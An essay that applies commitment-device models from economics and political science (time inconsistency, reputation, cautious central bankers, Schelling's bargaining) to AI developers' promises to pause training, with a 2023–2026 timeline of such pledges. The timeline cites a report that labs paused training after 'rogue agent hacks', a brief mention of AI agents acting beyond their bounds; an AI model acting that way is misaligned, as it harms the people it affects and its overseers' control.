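# Commitment devices from economics and political science applied to AI pause promises

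## Pause promises and why they are hard to keep

A pause promise is an AI developer's public promise to stop or delay training or releasing a model if a stated condition is met. Most come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The condition is usually that a model has a dangerous ability the developer does not yet know how to contain. Economists and political scientists have long studied similar promises, such as a central bank's promise to keep inflation low, a government's promise to hold an exchange rate, and people's promises to themselves to save more. Such promises are easier to make than to keep, because the sacrifice comes later, when the promiser may have good reasons to back out.

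### What a pause promise contains

In a simple pause promise, a developer commits to stop if its model can walk a beginner through making a biological weapon and the developer cannot yet block such requests. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to build them. In the primer's worked example, the weapons capability is a "tripwire". Once a model has it, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from extracting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot manage this should not even keep such a model, which probably means halting development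 as the warning signs appear.

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked whether a developer was prepared to pause capability improvements until its protective measures caught up. A week earlier, Anthropic (2023) had published such a policy, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Other companies followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with such frameworks, including Amazon and xAI.

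Developers cannot easily tell when a model has reached the tripwire. They cannot run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which amateurs get a model and try to make and release a weapon, so they rely on easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise these policies and later worked on Anthropic's, describes a wide "grey zone" in which it is unclear whether a model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

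### Ulysses and the calm year

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He wants to hear the song and live, so he stops his rowers' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to keep him there however much he begs. When the song begins he does beg, and the crew rows on. In Spinoza's retelling, which the political theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Ulysses afterwards thanks his comrades for carrying out his original intention.

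Ulysses faced what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer be the planner's best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Good intentions do not help much, because Ulysses formed his on the open sea and would be in a different state once he could hear the Sirens. He was saved because he foresaw this and made sure beforehand that he could not act on a change of mind.

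Suppose a developer promises to halt if a model trips a certain test, and no model is yet close to doing so. The promise requires almost no sacrifice at that point, and it immediately reassures regulators and makes it easier to hire researchers who care about safety. Two years later, a new model trips the test. The missing safeguard needs four months of work, a rival is weeks behind, and investors are waiting for the release. The developer has already gained the goodwill from making the promise, so it now faces only the disadvantages of keeping it.

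Unlike Ulysses, whose desires changed when he heard the song, a developer may come to have reason to break its promise without any change in what it wants. Its managers may fear catastrophe as much as they did two years before and still find that halting has become the worse option, because they can no longer gain anything from having promised it. Economists have a formal model of this pattern, in which a government promises low inflation.

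Close rivals like the one in the story do exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors may be a weaker force than they are in the story. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November 2026 delay, but one price movement after a delay of weeks is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long halt.

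How much the rival matters depends on how much ground the developer would lose by halting. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways a single developer can hold back. In "burning a lead", a developer that is far enough ahead slows down and spends the time on safety without falling behind. In "dropping out of the race", it stops even though others will overtake it. A developer can make a promise when it has a lead to burn, then find that keeping it means dropping out. If it was a year ahead when it made the promise but is only three weeks ahead when a test result triggers the halt, it has to give up far more than it expected.

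Carlsmith also gives a numerical example in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing anyway, rushing too lowers the risk by ten points and leaves your country in charge if things go well, but if it holds back, rushing raises the risk by forty points. The figures are made up, but they show how a developer with steady values could sincerely promise restraint while it expected others to hold back too, and then prefer to race once they did not.

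People sometimes depart from a plan because it was bad or the facts have changed, not because they gave in to temptation. Karnofsky uses this point to defend Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment, a change for which he takes significant responsibility. He argues that AI moves fast, and that a company that commits itself based on a poor forecast may later have to do things that are no good for safety. He grants that critics' fear of motivated reasoning is fair up to a point. I would state the difficulty more strongly than he does, because a developer will give the public much the same explanation whether it has learned something or merely been tempted.

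### The parts of a commitment

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a later choice impossible or less attractive, or gives it to someone else. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, which made it impossible for him to steer for the rocks and left the crew with a decision that would otherwise have been his. A developer could make further training less attractive by signing a contract to pay a large penalty if it trains past a certain point.

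Commitment devices are meant to make promises credible. A promise is credible when others believe it because, when the time comes to keep it, the promiser will either have an interest in doing so or have no choice. A developer may be sincere when it promises in a calm year to pause later, but sincerity alone does not make the promise credible.

The opposite of commitment is discretion, the freedom to decide each time without being held to an earlier plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development and writes that he believes AI can be built safely, adding in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a pause promise of a sort, but it leaves the company full discretion because the only condition is what its leaders believe.

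A firmer promise needs a trigger, such as Carnegie's tripwire, that puts the promised action into effect. Because the tests are only approximate, a developer can set the trigger early and halt when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold. This buffer adds safety but causes false alarms, and each false alarm gives the company a reason to loosen the trigger.

Many promises also contain an escape clause, a written exception that lets the promiser depart from the promise in stated circumstances. METR suggested one in 2023 for cases where careful developers slow down and careless ones do not. A developer could go on scaling if it believed the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking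 the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. A company would not make that admission lightly, which keeps the exception from undoing the promise.

An override is the power to cancel, amend or ignore a commitment, together with the procedure and consequences of doing so. It differs from an escape clause, which a developer can use while still following its own text. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes were small, and Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy. He also concedes that outsiders easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

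### Binding oneself and binding others

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes nonstrategic precommitment, in which people bind themselves against their own later desires, from strategic precommitment, in which they bind themselves to change what others do. Seneca gives an example of the first. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters that other Romans had sent to his enemy Pompey, and burned them to avoid any chance of becoming angry. As an example of the second, Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, observes that people sometimes commit themselves to anger "to get their way". A negotiator who is certain to fly into a rage at a low offer tends to get a better one.

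Caesar's fire would have worked even if nobody had ever heard of it, but the negotiator's temper is useless unless the other side knows about it and believes it is real.

Pause promises are meant both to bind the company that makes them and to influence others. Karnofsky recalls that one aim of the original policies was to push companies into building safeguards in time, which is self-binding of Caesar's kind. Other aims were to try out practices that regulators might later require and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". Amodei likewise describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract talent and lead its competitors to copy them. If a company makes a promise chiefly to influence its rivals and they do not respond, it loses much of its reason to keep the promise.

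In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster, like many other writers, treated constitutions as a form of self-binding, in which a people ties its own hands against its predictable follies. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster came to think that Seip had overstated the point but was closer to the truth than those who see constitution-making as essentially self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses plugged the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied up.

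Constitutional theorists have raised related concerns about precommitment. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework that one generation ratified should have such power over people who live two centuries later. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on the same debate, calls the two broadest objections to precommitment the "non-bindingness problem" and the "binding-others problem". The first is that people who make a commitment may be able to undo it, and the second is that the commitment may bind people other than those who made it.

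Both objections apply to a company. The executives who adopt a pause policy may be able to amend it, while the people who have to live with it include staff who had no say in it and later managers and shareholders. Anthropic gained many new shareholders in November 2026, when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

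Seip's remark also applies to what developers ask of governments. Amodei's November essay calls for slowing AI by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This rule would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. Carlsmith's argument gives a better reason for it than Anthropic's self-interest. When one developer drops out of the race, the others still pose the danger it wanted to avoid, so restraint that binds several developers at once may be worth more than any promise one makes alone.

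### Four questions for any device

Commitment devices differ a great deal in their details, and four questions bring out most of what matters about them:

1. Who judges that the trigger has been met?
2. Who acts?
3. Who can override the commitment, and at what cost?
4. Who is hurt by a breach, and can they punish it?

Ulysses had good answers to all of these questions. The trigger required little judgement, because the Sirens sat in a known place and the ship was either within earshot or not. The crew, rather than Ulysses, carried out the plan. He could shout for release, but the crew had wax in their ears and an earlier order to refuse him. They also had their own reason to keep him tied up, because they would have drowned with him.

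The simplest pause promise, which a company writes and enforces itself, does badly on the same questions. The company runs the tests, interprets results about which honest people can disagree, and then has to stop its own work. It can override the promise by publishing a new document, with some damage to its reputation. A breach would mostly hurt the general public, who may never learn that the trigger was met and could not directly punish the company if they did.

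### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds (British government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). In February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause. In September 2026 Anthropic followed OpenAI in temporarily halting some training, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic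 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

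## Economic models of broken promises and of delegation to someone more cautious

Economists can explain why a sincere promise is broken even when no one is foolish or dishonest. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best policy available at the time can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. The government in their model wants what the public wants, knows what effects its policies will have and takes the whole future into account. It can still do worse because people anticipate its choices and adjust their behavior beforehand.

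### Houses on the flood plain

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses are up, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that the government will give in once the houses exist, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses on the plain would prevent this.

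A policy is "consistent", in Kydland and Prescott's sense, if it is the best choice at each date, given what people have already done. Suppose there are two periods. Let S be society's welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and p₂ the government's policy in the second. A consistent government chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

This counts the direct effect of the policy and its effect on what people do in the second period. The best plan, made at the start, would add another term to the left-hand side:

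(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term exists because people in the first period act on the policy they expect in the second. A consistent government leaves it out, since the houses are already built when it chooses the second-period policy. The two plans agree only if the extra term is zero, for instance when nobody considers future policy.

"It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently," Kydland and Prescott write. Each levee is worth its cost when the government builds it, but nothing makes the government consider how the expectation of a levee affected people's earlier decisions to build homes on the flood plain.

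A developer can get into the same position. If customers, lenders and suppliers doubt that it will ever halt, they will sign contracts and build data centres around its next model. Each contract then makes it more expensive to halt after a bad test result.

### What a broken promise costs

Kydland and Prescott also applied their argument to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, used that case to study cheating and reputation. The version below is close to one they used in an earlier paper and gives easy numbers. Society's loss in a year is

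L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k)².

The first part is the harm from inflation, π, which grows with the square of π. The second part is the harm from producing too little. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people. Output therefore rises with surprise inflation, π − πᵉ, and with good luck, ε. The government wants output to be k above its normal level because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation.

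The government first promises zero inflation. People then form their expectations and sign contracts, and only afterwards does the government choose the actual rate. Take λ = 1, k = 2 and no shocks, with inflation in per cent:

| What people expect | What the government does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise: 0% | 2 |
| 0% | Breaks it by surprise: 1% | 1 |
| 2% | Breaks it as expected: 2% | 4 |
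| 2% | Keeps it anyway: 0% | 8 |

If people believe the promise of zero inflation, the government can reduce the loss from 2 to 1 by letting inflation reach 1%, which gives it half the extra output it wants. But people know the government's aims, so they will expect 2% inflation, the rate at which the government no longer gains by surprising them. Output then returns to its normal level, but inflation remains, and the loss is 4. That is twice the loss from a promise believed and kept, even though the government has made the best choice available to it.

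Deciding to hold inflation at zero does not solve the problem. Once people have built 2% inflation into their wages, zero inflation makes labour too expensive and causes a recession. The resulting loss is 8, four times the loss from keeping a zero-inflation promise that everybody believes.

The terms carry over to a halt decision roughly as follows:

| Term | Central bank | Developer that has promised to halt |
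|---|---|---|
| π | Inflation | How far it carries on after the trigger |
| πᵉ | Inflation people expect | How far staff, investors and regulators expect it to carry on |
| k | Extra output the government wants | Revenue and progress it hopes to gain by carrying on |
| ε | Shock to the economy | News that arrives after the promise, such as a false alarm or a rival's advance |
| λ | Weight on output against inflation | Weight on progress against danger |

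### When reputation is enough

A government sets policy every year, so people can punish it for cheating by not believing it the next time. Barro and Gordon assume that after a surprise, people expect the high rate for one year and then trust the government again. In the example, cheating lowers this year's loss from 2 to 1 and raises next year's from 2 to 4. If the government values next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's, reputation is enough to make it keep its promise when 2q is at least 1, which means q is at least one half.

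Barro and Gordon call the gain from cheating the "temptation" and the later loss the "enforcement". In the model they use for their main results, the benefit of surprise inflation rises linearly, and the temptation to abandon zero inflation always exceeds the enforcement, so reputation can support only a compromise. The lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate there would be without a promise, where q is the discount factor. This is about 5% of that rate if q is 0.9, and a third of it if q is 0.5. An impatient government therefore does better to make a modest promise and keep it.

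A sudden jump in temptation can lead even a patient policymaker to break a promise. Suppose k doubles from 2 to 4 for one year. Cheating that year gains 4, while the punishment the next year, when k is back to 2, is at most 2. Barro and Gordon therefore expect high inflation in wars and other emergencies. The temptation to break a pause promise is likely to jump just when the pause is due, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too.

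They also find that a government whose temptation to inflate varies should "bite the bullet" in quiet years by keeping inflation lower than people expect. This does some harm at the time, but it keeps expectations low so that the government can inflate when that matters most. A developer could build credibility in the same way, by accepting short delays when they do little harm. But the government in the model builds credibility so that it can inflate in an emergency, and an emergency is when a pause promise is supposed to hold.

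Reputation also fails to enforce promises if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the government has no future trust to lose, so it cheats. People foresee this and will distrust it that year whatever it does, so it also has nothing to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A developer that thinks its next model will settle the race for good is in much the same position as a government in its last year.

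Longer punishments help, and in the example q would need to be only a third if people never trusted a cheat again. But Barro and Gordon cannot satisfactorily say how long distrust will last, and they point out that harsh punishment does harm when people cannot tell cheating from bad luck. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper given in December 1986, the economist Kenneth Rogoff calls reputation "quite fragile" because the public has to agree on when a breach has occurred and what follows from it. Such agreement is easier when the rules are simple and harder when a promise depends on ambiguous capability tests.

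### Appointing someone more cautious

A government that cannot trust its own later judgement can give the decision to someone else. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose society puts a weight of 1 on output and the appointee puts a lower weight, λ′, on it. People know the appointee's views, so they expect inflation of λ′k. With k = 2 and λ′ = 0.25, they expect 0.5% instead of 2%.

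The drawback appears when a shock hits. Shocks average zero and have variance σ², and society would want inflation to absorb half of each one. The appointee sets inflation at λ′k − λ′ε/(1 + λ′) and so absorbs less. Judged by society's own weight, the average loss is

½k²(1 + λ′²) + ½σ²(1 + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)².

As λ′ falls from 1 to 0, the first part shrinks because people expect less inflation, and the second part grows because the appointee leaves more of each shock to fall on output. The best choice depends on how large the shocks are:

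| Appointee's weight on output | Society's average loss | σ² = 0 | σ² = 4 | σ² = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ′ = 1 (same as society) | 4 + 0.25σ² | 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| λ′ = 0.25 (cautious) | 2.125 + 0.34σ² | 2.125 | 3.485 | 12.325 |
| λ′ = 0 (cares only about inflation) | 2 + 0.5σ² | 2 | 4 | 17 |

With no shocks, society should appoint the most cautious person it can find. With moderate shocks the middle candidate is best, and with very large shocks even that candidate does worse than someone who shares society's views. In that last case, a weight of about 0.63 would do better than either, with a loss of about 10.7. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal appointee places "a large, but finite, weight on inflation", so society always gains from some extra caution but should not appoint someone who cares only about inflation. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open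 Economy*, find that the central bank should be more independent of the government when surprise inflation has larger benefits, and is therefore more tempting.

A cautious delegate at an AI company, such as a trustee or a member of a safety committee, would face different kinds of shocks. A test may turn out to be faulty, or a much less careful rival may be about to overtake the company. A delegate who cared only about danger from the company's own model would halt in every case and might never agree to restart. How much this matters depends on how often halts would be mistaken and how much harm they would do.

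Whoever appoints a more cautious delegate will often regret the choice. Rogoff imagines Congress sincerely complaining that its central banker keeps interest rates too high, since wages are already set and a little surprise inflation would help. Congress reappoints the banker anyway because it wants people to expect low inflation next year. A company could likewise resent a delegate during a halt and still want to keep one if it expects to need people's trust again.

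Delegation also requires finding the right person, and candidates can pretend to be more cautious than they are. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be sure what a central banker really wants. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements, much as voters do with politicians. He added that long terms may help by giving the banker a reason to care about later years.

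### Overrides, fines and notice periods

Rogoff's cautious banker responds badly to large shocks. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model deals with this by letting the government overrule the banker, with a penalty for doing so. In a simplified example, the banker cares only about inflation and people expect zero inflation. The government would gain 1 by overruling the banker in an ordinary year, so it leaves the banker alone if the penalty is 4.

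Now suppose a severe recession arrives, with ε = −4. The banker would prefer 0% inflation and the government 3%. At 0%, the government would gain 9 by stepping in, well above the cost. The banker foresees this and sets inflation at 1% instead. The government would then gain only 4 by taking over, so it has no reason to act. In the full model, people anticipate such concessions and expect slightly more inflation, but the logic is the same.

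Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, notes that on this account the government never dismisses or overrules the banker. Instead, the bank sometimes gives way, and only in part. A record without overrides is therefore weak evidence of independence. If a company's board has never overruled its safety committee, the committee may be strong, or it may have learned what the board will accept. Overruling the committee has to harm the company more than it would help in an ordinary dispute, but less than it would help in a real emergency.

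Even a small penalty for breaking a promise can help. In the inflation example, a penalty of 1 is enough to make a promise of zero inflation credible without any help from reputation. A penalty of 0.25 is too small for that, but it makes a promise of 1% inflation credible. This reduces the loss from 4 to 2.5, which is three quarters of the improvement from the larger penalty.

Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, model commitment as a limited penalty for departing from an announced rule. They ask how large the penalty must be to prevent self-fulfilling fears or hopes, as when banks expect a bailout and so take reckless risks that make one necessary. If policy can vary smoothly and the game is played once, almost any penalty is enough. A central bank can commit to a rescue slightly smaller than the one it would later prefer, which makes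 the reckless bets unprofitable. If the central bank has only a few distinct options, the penalty generally has to be larger. A complete halt is an all-or-nothing option, so an AI developer may find it easier to make a graded promise credible, such as a promise to slow training or restrict a release to fewer customers.

Stronger commitment can make outcomes worse when the game repeats. In an earlier version of the paper, Barthélemy and Mengus (2022) applied their analysis to Barro and Gordon's model and found that raising the penalty for breaking promises beyond a certain point made the best attainable outcome worse. Reputation restrains a government through the prospect of a worse future if it breaks its promises. A commitment strong enough to rule out every outcome but one also rules out that worse future.

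In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed paying the central banker by results. *Deus ex machina* (Bilbiie 2006) describes this as a contract whose penalty rises in proportion to excess inflation. In the example, the right penalty is 2 for each percentage point. It cancels the banker's incentive to raise inflation, so people expect zero inflation, and it leaves the banker free to respond to shocks as society wants. The average loss is 2 + 0.25σ², which is lower than for any of Rogoff's appointees whenever there are shocks.

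A government can get the same result by giving the bank an artificially low target. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that the target should be society's ideal inflation rate minus the expected drift. In the example, the target is −2%, and inflation then drifts up to zero. A developer that expects its managers to bend the rules by a predictable amount could set its danger threshold correspondingly lower.

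A cautious appointee may still be useful alongside these devices. Herrendorf and Lockwood show this in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* for cases where the temptation varies in ways that a contract or target cannot fully correct. A contract also has to depend on something measurable, such as the inflation figures that statisticians publish every month. A company could cut its executives' pay for every week that training continued past a danger threshold, but someone would first have to establish that the model had crossed that threshold.

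A target that is right today may be wrong in five years, and the central bank may be the first to know. Letting it change the target brings the temptation back. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, show that a bank can safely set its own target if it does so one period ahead. The bank receives

T = −b(π − τ),

where τ is the target and b the penalty for each point of inflation above it. The bank must have set both numbers in the previous period. This year it can change next year's numbers, but it has to live with the ones it chose last year.

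The delay works because firms set this year's prices partly on the inflation they expect next year. When the bank chooses next year's target in advance, it takes into account how its choice will affect those expectations. If it waited until next year to choose, firms would have already acted on their expectations, and the bank would be tempted to ignore them.

The bank might also mislead people about what it knows, because the economy benefits now if firms expect low inflation next year. But if the bank makes low inflation sound likely, it also gets a lower target and can expect larger penalties. In Clayton and Schaab's model, these two incentives cancel exactly. When firms look several years ahead, the notice must be longer. In one standard version of the model, a window of about five years, like the Bank of Canada's, covers nearly all the promises that matter.

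A developer could adopt a similar rule and give six months' notice before loosening a danger threshold. If it had a finished model waiting and a rival a few weeks behind, a threshold that loosened in six months would do little to help it release that model first. The developer could still correct a threshold it had come to think was mistaken. But notice is of little use unless someone penalises the developer for ignoring the threshold still in force, as the government does in Clayton and Schaab's model.

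### Who can dismiss the delegate?

All these remedies assume that the government leaves the arrangement alone. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum objected that it has no more reason to do so than it had to keep its original promise. Contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the temptation to inflate, he argued; "they merely relocate it". A government tempted to inflate is also tempted to dismiss the cautious banker or stop enforcing the contract.

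McCallum's argument implies that a government will not enforce a good contract. Bilbiie goes further and argues that it will not write one in the first place. In his models, a government free to choose the contract picks one that leads back to the high-inflation outcome. Making the contract hard to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it. Bilbiie concludes that societies should rely more on genuine independence and on reputation.

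The most practical reply is Rogoff's argument that a central bank helps even if the legislature can revoke its charter, so long as revoking it is slow. Surprise inflation works only briefly, until people adjust their contracts. If repeal takes a year of hearings and debate, the government loses the chance to surprise them. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) support this by showing how political institutions can slow the rewriting of a delegation contract, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it. They consider the European Central Bank a credible example.

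Rogoff concedes that if every legislator wanted to reverse the central bank's decision, nobody would use the right to stall. A legislature usually contains some opponents, because inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors. But the members of a company's board may all want the release, and they can meet the same afternoon.

Lohmann explains why governments keep monetary institutions that they can create and abolish by decree. Governments that had fixed their exchange rates under the gold standard or the European Monetary System could have left at will, yet they often made great sacrifices to stay in. She argues that creating an institution draws a public line, and that an audience of voters, wage-setters and investors will punish a government that crosses it. Dismissing central bankers makes front-page news, so it is harder to explain away as a misunderstanding than a broken policy promise.

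Audiences differ in how well they can judge a broken promise and how severely they can punish it. Voters can remove a government, but most know little about monetary policy and cannot tell a good excuse from a bad one. Specialists can tell the difference but have little power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had several audiences. It regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to expert observers, who accepted the explanations. If the federal government tried to change the bank, it faced opposition from the regional governments, which appointed most of the bank's council and could use the second chamber of parliament to delay changes to the bank's law.

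An AI company can use part of this approach. If it has to announce the removal of a safety committee, it cannot present the removal as a technical adjustment. But the people best able to judge whether a halt decision was sound are a small group of researchers and officials, and the company's own staff are among the few who can punish the company quickly. Lohmann warns that countries that copy another country's central bank do not automatically acquire the audiences that would punish a broken commitment, and this also applies to companies that copy another company's committee.

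### Where the comparison with a halt breaks down

In these models, a central bank gains from inflation only if people did not expect it. When they do expect it, only the harm remains, so the government itself would choose to be bound. A developer that breaks a pause promise, by contrast, gets a better model and a lead over its rivals even if everyone expected the breach.

This can reverse the result. In the inflation example, the government loses 2 if it keeps a promise that people believe, and 4 once nobody believes it. Suppose a developer also loses 2 by keeping its promise, but only 1.5 once everyone expects it to carry on developing, because the lead is worth more than the lost goodwill. The developer then does better by being known to break its word. Reputation will not restrain it, however patient it is, and it has no reason of its own to appoint a cautious delegate. Someone outside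 the company would have to increase the loss from breaking the promise. The figure of 1.5 is invented, and a company that depends heavily on the trust of its staff or regulators might lose more.

Punishment is also less automatic for AI developers. When wage-setters stop believing a central bank, they demand higher wages to protect themselves, and this alone hurts the government. People who stop believing a developer have no similar way to protect themselves. Employees can resign and regulators can investigate, but they have to choose to do so and accept the sacrifice or effort involved.

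In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker shares society's losses, but an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Even a company that sincerely wanted a cautious delegate would therefore tend to choose one less cautious than the public would like.

The models also treat mistakes as repairable. After a year of high inflation, a government can do better the next year, but a disaster caused by an AI system might leave no such chance. If a mistaken halt delays the company by a few months and a mistaken release cannot be undone, the company should want a more cautious delegate than the table of appointees suggests. This is less clear if the halt lets a careless rival take a lasting lead. The inflation model leaves out that possibility because it includes only the public and one government, with no rival government.

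## Strategic models: burned bridges, automatic responses and rivals

When a developer halts, its competitors will decide how to respond. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in haggling, strikes and nuclear strategy. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a player who gives up an option can force the other side to adjust. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

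### Gaining by giving up a choice

Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, and he would rather walk away, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

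The seller could get around the bet by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel it, and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. If the buyer had bet with many people, the seller would find it much harder to buy them all off. Similarly, a developer that owed a penalty to one business partner could negotiate its way out, but it could hardly do so with thousands of customers.

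The buyer gets his price only if the seller knows about the bet. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all human life if anyone attacks, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

The other side also has to learn of the commitment in time. In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller bargain by mail, and each letter binds its writer once signed. If the buyer commits to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller commits to accept no less than $19,000 before either letter arrives, they cannot trade. Two AI developers would get stuck in a similar way if each promised, in the same week, to pause only after the other had paused.

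Finally, the other side needs a way to give in. When the Greek general Xenophon wanted to discourage an attack, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine and left the enemy free to retreat. Schelling tells the story in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and uses a legal term to explain that Xenophon left the enemy the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. A company that will go bankrupt without its next release may be unable to take that chance, even if it clearly sees that its rivals have bound themselves.

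Loopholes weaken a commitment even before anyone uses them. Western governments held West Berlin with troops and had plainly committed themselves to defending it. Their commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Berlin Wall went up, they decided that it did not oblige them to use force. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected that decision.

He therefore advises tying a threat to acts that everyone can see, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer's promise to delay its next model is hard to believe for the same reason if the developer never published a schedule.

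### Bridges, machines and chance

An army can commit itself irreversibly by burning the bridge behind it. It can no longer retreat, so an enemy who expected it to run must now expect a fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar in the 1950s when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off mainland China from which he could not easily have withdrawn them under fire. An AI developer has few ways to make a pause irreversible, because it can resume a halted training run, and if it deletes a finished model it can train another.

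An automatic response removes the decision without removing the option. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a "doomsday machine" whose computer would set off enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth if it detected an attack. People can also carry out an automatic response. A 1949 Norwegian directive told officers to mobilise if an armed attack came, even without a government order. It also told them to treat any order to stop as false, much as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his pleas for release.

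An automatic response is only as reliable as its trigger. Automatic rules are easier to accept for AI pauses than for wars, because a false alarm would delay a model by some weeks or months, whereas with a doomsday machine it would be fatal.

Schelling also describes threats that leave something to chance. Suppose a government rates the harm of losing a city at 10 and the harm of a nuclear war at 1,000. It would never choose war to save the city, but it might take a step that carried a 0.5% risk of war, because the expected harm is only 5. Its opponent faces the same risk and may back down first. Schelling wrote that in Berlin the United States was threatening "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand". Such threats are a poor model for a pause promise because they work by raising the danger that a pause is supposed to reduce.

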